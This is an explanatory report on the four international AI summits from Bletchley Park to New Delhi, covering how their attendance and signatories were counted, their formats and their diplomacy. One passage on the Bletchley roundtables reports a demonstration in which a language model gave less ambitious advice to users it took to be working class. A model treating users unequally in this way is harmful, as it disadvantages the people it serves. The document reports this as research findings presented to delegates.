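# The size and format of the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

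## The four AI summits and how their size is counted

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments have hosted since 2023. A diplomatic summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, but the AI summits have also included ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners, and the most recent was open to the public. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. At every summit so far, states have endorsed at least one joint text, none of them legally binding.

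No treaty or permanent body governs the AI summit series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, calls the series an "improvised sequence". Each host has chosen its own guests, programme and way of counting people. Published figures for the size of a summit run from 100 to 600,000, and much of that range comes from differences in how people were counted.

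### How the series began

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, agreed with US President Joe Biden in June 2023 to host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In August his government chose Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, as the venue. The summit aimed to build consensus on rapid international action at the frontier of AI, according to the official release, which Bletchley Park (2023) also published. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Sunak argued that the world could enjoy the benefits of AI only if governments dealt with its risks, and the participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year.

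The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared statement on the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them together. The same day, the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that a full summit would follow in France.

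South Korea and the UK co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. France held its AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India's AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi. The organisers planned a five-day event but kept the exhibition open for a sixth day. The summits' titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the guest list grew as the subject widened.

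### What the numbers count

News reports and commentaries use the word "participants" for at least seven different quantities. Two of these are the number of governments the host invited and the number that came, which can differ even at a small meeting. New Zealand is on the Bletchley guest list but not among the countries represented in the original declaration, while Chile is in the declaration but not on the guest list.

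Three more counts cover people who travel to the event. A delegate is someone the host invites to the official sessions. A side-event participant goes to a conference, dinner or workshop near the summit, often with a different organiser and no access to the official rooms. Exhibition attendance, or footfall, is the number of entries at a venue, so someone who comes on three days may add three to the total. Online views are an even less precise measure of attendance, since one viewer can open a stream many times and leave after a few seconds.

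The last quantity is the number of signatories, meaning the states and international organisations that signed a text. This number can rise after a summit ends, as it did for two of the four.

### Where the sources disagree

The figure of 100 people for Bletchley Park was originally a plan. A month before the summit, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to organise it, wrote that there would be "around 100 attendees". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), this was because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting. Laura Caroli later wrote in *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the UK had capped its summit at 100 individuals representing 30 countries. After the event, however, the UK government counted approximately 150 representatives.

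The guest list helps to explain the gap. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page of confirmed attendees, updated the day before the opening, lists 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 7 multilateral bodies. One person from each of these 120 organisations would already have exceeded the limit. The better figure for attendance is 150.

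The dispute over whether there were 28 or 29 parties is about how to count the European Union. The official list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 29 entries: 28 countries, including the host, and the EU. Leaving out both the EU and the host gives 27. The summary of the UK government's press release referred to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China", as if the EU were one of the 28, but the same release later referred to 28 countries "as well as the EU". A British minister later told UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 30.

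The Seoul summit produced two texts with separate lists of signatories, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement on the second. Caroli's analysis for CSIS lists 29, 11 and 61 signatories for the first three summits, but the apparent drop at Seoul arises because the 11 includes only those who signed the leaders' declaration. Counting the ministers' statement instead gives 29, 28 and about 60. The ministers' signatories were nearly the same as Bletchley's, except that Brazil, China and Ireland were missing and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

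For Paris, CSIS gives more than 1,000 participants, including several dozen heads of state, while The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* reports around 1,500 guests. The figures are compatible because "more than 1,000" is a minimum for the whole summit, and 1,500 is the number of guests due at the Grand Palais on the first day, before political leaders from around 100 countries held their plenary on the second. Neither figure includes the wider programme. According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), more than 800 people had worked in preparatory groups since summer 2024, a weekend of cultural events was open to the public, and more than 100 side events accompanied the summit's closing day.

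Estimates of how many countries attended the Paris summit also vary slightly. The summit statement refers to participants from over 100 countries, while Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that Australia joined "over 90 other countries".

Three sources give different counts of the Paris signatories. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 names, covering 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The list in the Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries because it adds bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, as well as the AI company Hugging Face, a French university and several campaign groups. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Because hosts differ on which organisations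 they include, the count of 58 countries is the safest figure to compare with the other summits.

The New Delhi figures rose for about six weeks. Indian officials count in lakh (L), a unit of 100,000. On 20 January 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) forecast over 150,000 visitors to the Expo, the summit's trade and public exhibition. At the start of February the government had 35,000 registrations, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit Registers Over 35,000 Participants* (2026). Shortly before the opening, *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026), from India's Prime Minister's Office, raised the forecast to over 250,000 visitors. The IT ministry's most senior civil servant gave the same figure for registrations, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Impact AI Summit 2026 sees 2.5L+ registrations, says MeitY Sec*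 (2026).

On 20 February the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the closing press conference that more than 500,000 visitors had seen the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026) and Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on the IT ministry's own website, both give a figure of 600,000 under the date 2 March. The Digital India page also lists over 900,000 online views.

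Part of the last increase may come from the extra day. Outlook Business reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) that the summit formally ended on Friday 20 February, but the Expo stayed open on Saturday. The unit also changed, from visitors to the exhibition to "attendees in person" at the whole summit. The ministry's statement gives no method of counting. Dividing 600,000 by the 250,000 registrations at the opening gives an average of 2.4 attendances per registered person, which is plausible over six days. Later registrations would lower that average. The 600,000 is therefore best read as attendances, and the number of separate people is probably smaller.

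The number of New Delhi signatories rose in a similar way, though each step is easy to trace. On the Friday, Vaishnaw reported more than 70. By the Saturday there were 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, and IANS reported a total of 91 in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. Reports of "88 nations" or "91 countries" counted the two organisations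 as states.

The table gives the best available figure for each quantity. A dash marks a missing number.

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 |
| Host | UK | South Korea, with the UK | France, with India | India |
| States invited | 27 besides the host | – | – | – |
| States present | 28, and the EU | at least 27, and the EU | about 100 | more than 100 |
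| Leaders' session | 10 countries backed its text on safety testing | 10 countries and the EU | several dozen heads of state; about 100 countries expected | 20 world leaders at the summit |
| Delegates | about 150 | – | 1,000 to 1,500 | – |
| Side events | a few beforehand; no headcount | – | more than 100; no headcount | about 500 sessions forecast; no separate headcount |
| Exhibition visits | no exhibition | – | stands for invited guests | more than 500,000 by 20 February; 600,000 attendances at the whole event |
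| Online views | – | – | – | more than 900,000 |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | ministers: 27 countries and the EU; leaders: 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |

### Comparing like with like

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) compare New Delhi's 600,000 recorded participants with over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The New Delhi figure is 6,000 times the Bletchley one, but the two count different things. Bletchley's 100 is a planned limit on invited people, while New Delhi's 600,000 is the total number of attendances over six days at a venue that included a trade fair.

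Using the actual Bletchley figure of 150 instead of the planned one lowers the ratio to 4,000, but this still compares delegates with visitors. The Bletchley figure excludes everyone who went to the preliminary events at the Royal Society, the British Academy and elsewhere, and the Paris figure excludes the public weekend and the side events. Only the New Delhi total includes the public programme.

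A fairer comparison counts delegates in official sessions. The 150 people at Bletchley were ministers, executives, academics and civil society leaders. For New Delhi, the Indian government expected around 500 innovators, researchers and technology chiefs and over 40 chief executives, according to News On AIR. It afterwards counted delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. One official per delegation would give 500 + 40 + 120 = 660 people, or 4.4 times Bletchley. Assuming five officials per delegation gives 500 + 40 + 600 = 1,140 people, or 7.6 times Bletchley and about the size of Paris. These rough sums rest partly on forecasts, but both ratios are below ten.

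Counting countries gives a similar answer. Bletchley was attended by 28 countries and New Delhi by more than 100, a ratio of a little under four. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with 28 for the original Bletchley text, a ratio of just over three.

The gap is narrower still for the leaders' meetings. Ten countries backed the safety-testing text from the leaders' day at Bletchley, according to *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. In New Delhi, a foreign ministry spokesman counted 20 world leaders and 45 delegations at ministerial level. A week before the opening, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) had forecast 15 to 20 heads of government and over 50 ministers. The diplomatic part of the summit was therefore about as large as its organisers had planned.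 The growth came from the public, with attendance at four times the January forecast for the Expo.

Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, praised the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. Nelson also objected that the organisers had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies attended. People with Expo passes could not take part in the leaders' talks.

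### Depth, breadth and legitimacy

Three terms help in judging what a larger or smaller summit achieves. The depth of an agreement is how far it commits its signatories to do something they would not otherwise have done. Agreements are deeper when they specify who will do what, by when, and how it will be checked. A promise that a particular agency will publish test results by a particular month is deeper than a promise to "promote cooperation", even if neither is legally binding.

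An agreement's breadth is how many states sign it and which ones. Breadth and depth can change separately. When New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2024, the agreement became broader but no deeper. Which states sign can also matter more than how many, since a few states are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI. The Paris statement had about 30 more signatories than the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

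Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that a body has the right to speak or decide on a matter. It depends on who takes part, how they decide and what they achieve. Velasco and colleagues link it to a summit's mandate, its authority to take up certain issues, and argue that the mandate is stronger when participating countries have explicitly agreed to it.

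## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the small invited meeting, in person and by video

The British and South Korean governments kept their summits small and limited the official sessions to invited guests. At Bletchley Park, the delegates met in person for two days. For Seoul, the hosts held the leaders' session by video and asked only the ministers to travel.

### The guest list at Bletchley Park

Sunak put two people from outside his government, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, in charge of preparing the summit. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford University. The two men served as sherpas, the diplomatic term for people who negotiate a summit's text on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet.

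The UK government wanted to begin by inviting a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area", according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Others could contribute at events before the summit.

Clifford had a stricter rule for companies. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but UKTN reported a month before the summit that he planned to admit only firms "building the most powerful models". He denied wanting to shut the others out and said the aim was proper scrutiny of companies whose systems might be dangerous.

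The final list extended beyond leading developers of large models to include the chip designer Arm, the defence company Helsing and the security firm Trail of Bits. Half of the 40 industry bodies on it had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Thirty-four of the 40 were technology companies, and the other six included trade bodies such as techUK. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, also had places.

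Six days after the summit, Clifford told MPs that the second day had a separate invitation list (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended only the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he put the number of people at just over 100. The official figure of about 150 covers both days, so the change of guests may explain the difference.

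### Day one: a finished declaration and eight closed roundtables

The summit's main text was ready before the discussions began. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the UK government opened the event on 1 November by announcing the Bletchley Declaration, which had already been signed. Nothing that delegates said at the roundtables could therefore change its wording. Clifford told the MPs that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the negotiations started. He also said that the UK had to keep the declaration fairly general because it was looking for common ground with China.

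The UK government had published the programme two weeks earlier. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, spoke first in the opening plenary. Speakers from countries at the frontier of AI development and from the Frontier AI Taskforce followed her. The taskforce was a British government research team that soon became the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The delegates then split up for four simultaneous roundtables on the risks of frontier AI, covering deliberate misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society such as election disruption and bias. Four more roundtables discussed what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about the risks. Organisers mixed officials, executives, researchers and campaigners at each table. If all 150 delegates had been there on the first day, each table would have had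 fewer than 40 people, or closer to 25 on Martin's figure.

Researchers from the Taskforce began every roundtable by presenting early results. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies, told the MPs that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a language model hints about a user's social class. The model's advice was less ambitious when the hints suggested the user was working class. Clifford used the example to rebut reports that the organisers had kept bias off the agenda.

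Four of the eight chairs came from governments: Donelan, the Canadian industry minister François-Philippe Champagne, the Singaporean communications minister Josephine Teo, and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser. The other four came from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the table on leaps in capability, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the table on society, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI chaired the table on national policy, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment chaired the table on international action.

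The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables. At the end of the day the chairs reported on the discussions in a livestream, according to Computer Weekly's review of the first day. The UK government also published a summary of each roundtable that evening, usually about half a dozen points long, and made clear that the summaries were not statements of British policy. They name no speakers other than the chairs, so readers could learn which arguments came up at each table but not who made them or who disagreed.

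Martin called Bletchley "more a conference than a summit". He thought the word "summit" might have been a mistake, since it can suggest tired leaders arguing over a binding text at four in the morning. His description fits the first day, when the text was already complete and the delegates only had to talk. On the second day, a smaller group produced its own text.

### Day two: the leaders' group and the ministers

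On 2 November the summit split into two parallel meetings. Sunak chaired one, a small group of governments, companies and experts, and Donelan chaired the other, for ministers.

The National described the plan for Sunak's group that morning. In an opening session, governments and international bodies would discuss priorities for AI over the next five years. Companies, academics and civil society representatives would then join them to discuss state-backed testing of AI models before release.

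The leaders' group included US Vice President Kamala Harris, Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to eNCA, a South African broadcaster. France, Germany and Australia also sent representatives. Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part by video. The participants varied in rank, and the UK government afterwards described them as "world leaders and their deputies".

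Clifford told the MPs that the UK had invited nine AI developers to the second day. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK added Elon Musk's company xAI and Mistral, a French company that Clifford thought important because it released open-source models.

The outcome was a second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which is a statement by the British chair on behalf of the participants. It lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, along with ten companies. That is one more company than Clifford's nine, because Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries.

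Donelan's meeting was for governments only, and ministers from all 28 countries were invited. Its main result was support for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Each country could nominate experts to advise him. Clifford expected most of them to be academics and said this would allow all 28 countries to take part on equal terms.

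The UK government published summaries of three roundtables from the second day. In the one Donelan chaired alone, some ministers raised the danger of deepfakes in elections due the following year. Donelan and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired another, on opportunities for international collaboration. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, led the third, on priorities up to 2028, which Sunak's group also discussed in its opening session.

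### China's partial invitation

China took a full part in the first day. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and one of the eight chairs came from its Academy of Sciences. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives were not included in the second day's talks, but Clifford told the MPs that China's minister had attended Donelan's meeting and supported the "State of the Science" report. By his account, China missed only the leaders' group and the testing agreement that came out of it. Clifford helped to run the summit, so his account is more reliable on who attended which meeting.

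When asked why China had not been part of the testing talks, Sunak said that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that British policy was to engage with China where possible while protecting against the risks. Clifford said that the organisers had planned a session for "like-mindeds only" from early on, and not because of any disagreement. One reason, he said, was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and the Western companies did not serve customers inside it. The other was that the testing would be "quite intrusive", so it suited countries that already worked together on security.

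The argument about separate markets applies to China but not to the other 17 countries outside the testing agreement. People in India, Brazil and Kenya could use Western AI systems, and the risks concerned their governments too. Those governments were absent because the UK had built the group around the G7 and a few close partners. Two Chinese companies were on the general guest list, but no Chinese company was among the nine developers in the leaders' group.

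### Seoul: a video call and a day of ministers

The Seoul summit kept this division between a small leaders' group and a wider meeting of ministers. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministers' part. The lists were not quite identical, since Mexico later signed the ministers' text and had not been at Bletchley. Unlike at Bletchley, the leaders met entirely online.

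South Korea's foreign minister held a welcome reception in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The leaders' session ran from 8:30 to 10:12 that evening, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It lasted 102 minutes, slightly longer than the 90 minutes sometimes given. It started at 12:30 p.m. in London and 7:30 a.m. in Washington.

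President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak chaired the call. According to the published programme, a limited number of participants were to give updates on how they were meeting their Bletchley commitments. Nine countries took part: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, joined them. So did companies including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, sent a video message.

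Divided among nine countries and three international organisations, 102 minutes comes to eight and a half minutes each, with no time left for companies. That is enough for prepared statements but hardly enough to negotiate a text. The leaders issued two documents, the Seoul Declaration and an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The annex was backed by the same ten countries and the EU as the Bletchley testing statement. Australia, the tenth country, backed both Seoul documents without joining the call.

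On 22 May the ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, co-chaired the meeting with Donelan. The first session was on strengthening AI safety, with presentations on the work of national AI safety institutes, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The second covered sustainability and resilience, including energy use, jobs and misinformation. The ministers then adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

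The ministerial meeting in Seoul was small even compared with Bletchley. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* reported 21 delegations, including those of the EU and the UN, and 22 leading figures from companies, universities and civil society.

South Korea's foreign ministry ran the all-day AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting. CSIS describes the forum and the summit as technically separate conferences, held at the same time and place with mostly the same participants. In *Opening Remarks*, Cho (2024), the foreign minister, welcomed panellists from a wide range of backgrounds, and a photograph in The Korea Times (2024) shows the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, in the front row. The forum let the Korean hosts hold speeches and panels without enlarging the ministers' meeting.

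### How many countries came to Seoul

Sources give 19, 28 or 30 countries for the ministers' day. All three figures are correct, but only 19 is the number of governments that attended in person.

The figure of 30 refers to invitations, while 28 is the number of signatories, made up of 27 countries and the EU. According to the British programme, the meeting would include representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN who were taking part in the report on the science of AI safety. Japan's foreign ministry expected about 30 invited countries.

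The figure of 19 governments comes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), which lists the governments at the ministers' sessions. Adding the European Commission and the UN makes 21, the same as the Korean count of delegations. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments because it covers both days and so includes Italy, which took part in the leaders' call.

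Nine of the 27 signatories to the ministers' statement did not attend the ministers' sessions: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. China attended but did not sign. The number of governments attending therefore fell from 28 at Bletchley to 19 in Seoul, although the meetings look almost the same size if signatures are counted instead.

Other groups shrank by much more. The British lists have 46 academic and civil society organisations for Bletchley and nine for Seoul. The number of companies and industry bodies fell from 40 to 18, and the number of international organisations from seven to three. The total, including the host governments, fell from 121 participating bodies to 50.

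Some absences were public three weeks before the Seoul summit. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported on 29 April that the Canadian and Dutch governments would not attend. Brazil was undecided because the summit clashed with a G20 event it was hosting. The EU's three leading technology officials, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Věra Jourová, would stay away, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had declined because an injury made flying difficult.

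Reports that Canada refused to go to Seoul are accurate about its position in April, but it did take part in the end. Its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, joined the leaders' call, and the Japanese list for the ministers' sessions includes Canada. The Netherlands did not attend but signed the ministers' statement. Brazil neither attended nor signed.

Several governments sent people below the rank of minister. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister and Germany a state secretary, and Switzerland had told Reuters that it would send an ambassador. Attendance held up much better on the leaders' call. Nine of the ten countries behind the Bletchley testing statement joined it, and the tenth backed the result.

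### What the small format made possible

The closed roundtables gave officials and researchers a chance to question AI companies directly. Clifford said after the first day that the companies had faced some "tough questions". The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told the press that the companies had admitted they did not fully know what their products were doing or whether their precautions were good enough. She compared the safety policies they presented to schoolchildren marking their own homework, and said many people in the room had told the companies that this was not good enough. She left convinced that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could.

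Van Huffelen's account is good evidence of frank talk because she was criticising the companies, whereas Clifford was defending an event he had organised. Perrigo found similar views among other delegates. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and often warns of extreme risks, was impressed by the quality of the discussions. He described the summit as a place for groundwork rather than policymaking.

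Delegates could also raise ideas that their governments or employers had not adopted. The summary of Teo's roundtable on loss of control mentions a possible pause in some aspects of frontier AI development. The UK government's closing summary lists eight more subjects for later summits. Some participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model is safe before releasing it, and others that governments should test models early in their training. None of these ideas appeared in the Bletchley Declaration, and the summaries do not attribute them to anyone by name.

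Small roundtables did not settle the harder disputes. Jess Whittlestone, a delegate from the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Perrigo that the summit had covered too many topics to find much agreement on open-source models. When MPs asked Clifford which subjects had been hardest, he named open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and how to treat countries that use AI but do not build it.

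A smaller group could agree a separate text on a subject that the whole meeting would not take up. Ten governments and the EU discussed pre-release testing with the companies that would have to submit to it, and produced a statement the same day. The UK could do this without having to persuade the other 18 countries or force them to oppose the statement. On the Seoul call, the same governments extended their cooperation to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The table shows which group produced each text.

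| Text | Date | Countries and organisations | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the time | signed |
| Safety testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and the AI companies present | outside the leaders' group |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | the same 10 countries and the EU | outside the leaders' group |
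| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | attended but did not sign |

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, according to *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024).

The short guest list probably also helped with speed. Clifford said he had joined the technology department only ten weeks before giving evidence to the MPs. In that time the British team had organised the meeting and secured a declaration backed by both the US and China. Martin thought inviting China was the most important choice, because no global rules would mean much without Beijing's signature.

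### Where the small format fell short

The official sessions were closed to the public. Police patrolled a temporary security perimeter around Bletchley Park, and protesters from the campaign group Pause AI stood outside the front gate with banners. Critics had objected as soon as Clifford announced the limit of about 100 guests, and one told Tech Monitor that the summit risked becoming a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

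The organisers responded by pointing to the events around the summit. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who attended the first day, recalled a great many of them, including an official fringe and a "fringe of the fringe" (Margetts, 2023, *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*). These events widened the debate but gave participants no seat at the roundtables. Van Huffelen valued the closed discussions but still wanted trade unions, workers and more countries from the Global South at the next summit.

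Keeping the press out also made the results harder to check. Readers of the summaries cannot tell whether one person or a whole table supported the idea of a pause, or whether a company accepted a criticism or merely heard it. The accounts of frank exchanges come from people who chose to speak afterwards, and Clifford declined to tell the MPs what individuals had said in closed sessions.

The format also depended on busy people wanting to come, and fewer did the second time. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, told Reuters that nothing would live up to the first gathering of its kind. Mozilla had been on the Bletchley list but skipped Seoul to concentrate on the summit in France.

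Lost novelty only partly explains the lower attendance. The hosts had always described Seoul as a "mini summit", and CSIS thought a lower turnout was to be expected at one. Brazil had a competing event, and a larger summit was due in France within a year. The pattern of absences suggests that the need to travel mattered too. Nearly all of the Bletchley leaders' group joined the video call, which took less than two hours, but the number of ministers and campaigners, who had to fly to Seoul, fell sharply.

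China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement was the clearest diplomatic loss. China is missing from all three texts that carry the Seoul name, but the ministers' statement was the only one open to it, because it was not part of the leaders' call that produced the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent. Landi reported that China had been involved in the talks but did not sign, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement.

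Landi gave no reason for the decision. Clifford had told the MPs in November that he expected China to take part in the Korean summit, and Chinese officials did attend the ministers' sessions in Seoul. But China did not sign the resulting statement, six months after the UK had presented China's signature as one of Bletchley's main achievements.

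## Paris: a hundred states, a leaders' plenary and a week of events

The AI Action Summit in Paris was far larger than the two summits before it, with participants from more than 100 countries. The two official days, 10 and 11 February 2025, took place at the Grand Palais, a large exhibition hall in the city centre. They ended a six-day programme, each part of which had its own entry rules.

### Why France wanted a larger summit

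French officials gave both diplomatic and economic reasons. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* from the Élysée, the French president's office, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven, and its officials argued that the missing countries, companies and civil society all needed a part in governing the technology. In Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), the Élysée also said it did not want a conversation only between the United States and China. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told Maddyness (2025) that the European idea of AI that serves everyone appealed to many countries in the Global South, and that the summit was a chance to bring them on board.

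Chappaz was also open about the economic reason. *European tech leaders descend on Paris for AI Action Summit* (Sifted, 2025) quotes her as saying the summit would "before anything else" demonstrate France's leadership and attractiveness in AI. A person close to the organisers told Sifted that France had chosen India as co-host because India could help Europe hold its own between the US and China.

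These two aims could conflict. Seven months before the summit, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) warned that France could build a coalition only if it convinced other countries that its concerns were genuine and not a way to protect its own AI companies. It also advised the French government to do more than reject the British and American focus on extreme risks, since public and expert opinion in France favored caution.

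### Building the summit from summer 2024

President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired France's national commission on AI, to prepare the summit. Five envoys under her each ran a working group, called a contact group, of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners. The groups covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. They began meeting in the summer of 2024 and proposed projects for the summit to launch. India belonged to all five and co-chaired the global governance group.

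An international steering committee met five times and gave the contact groups general direction. The French foreign ministry says the committee included some 30 countries and international institutions, while the Élysée says some 40. The ministry also says the contact groups had more than 800 participants, compared with more than 700 according to the Élysée. The Élysée uses the figure of 800 for the companies and civil society organisations that Bouverot's team consulted, so the ministry may have confused the two numbers.

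More than 200 people worked in the group on public-interest AI, more than attended the whole Bletchley summit. The governance group had 70 partners and the group on work almost 40. The trust group, which dealt with safety, included more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. Bouverot's team also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended, and a public consultation drew several thousand contributions.

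Other organisations could propose events for the official "Road to the Summit", and about 100 took place around the world. One was a conference in November 2024 where AI companies reported their progress on the safety promises they had made in Seoul. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted it with GovAI, a British research organisation. Claire Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI article from the month before the summit, that about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people had been invited. They expected this breadth to bring in emerging AI powers such as India and to open discussion of how to share the benefits of AI, but thought it might dilute the earlier focus on safety.

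### The programme from 6 to 11 February

The week began with a two-day scientific conference on the campus of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools. More than 3,800 people took part, according to the institute's *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). That was far more than the number of guests expected at the Grand Palais. Participants included students, teachers and entrepreneurs as well as researchers and officials, and the organisers put recordings online. Not all of the 94 speakers shared Bletchley's outlook. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued that the debate had to go beyond safety to how AI could strengthen democracy.

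On the weekend of 8 and 9 February, anyone could attend events on AI and culture at venues across the city. Artists showed work they had made with AI, and speakers discussed copyright and the future of museums. On the Sunday, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was also due to lead an enlarged meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

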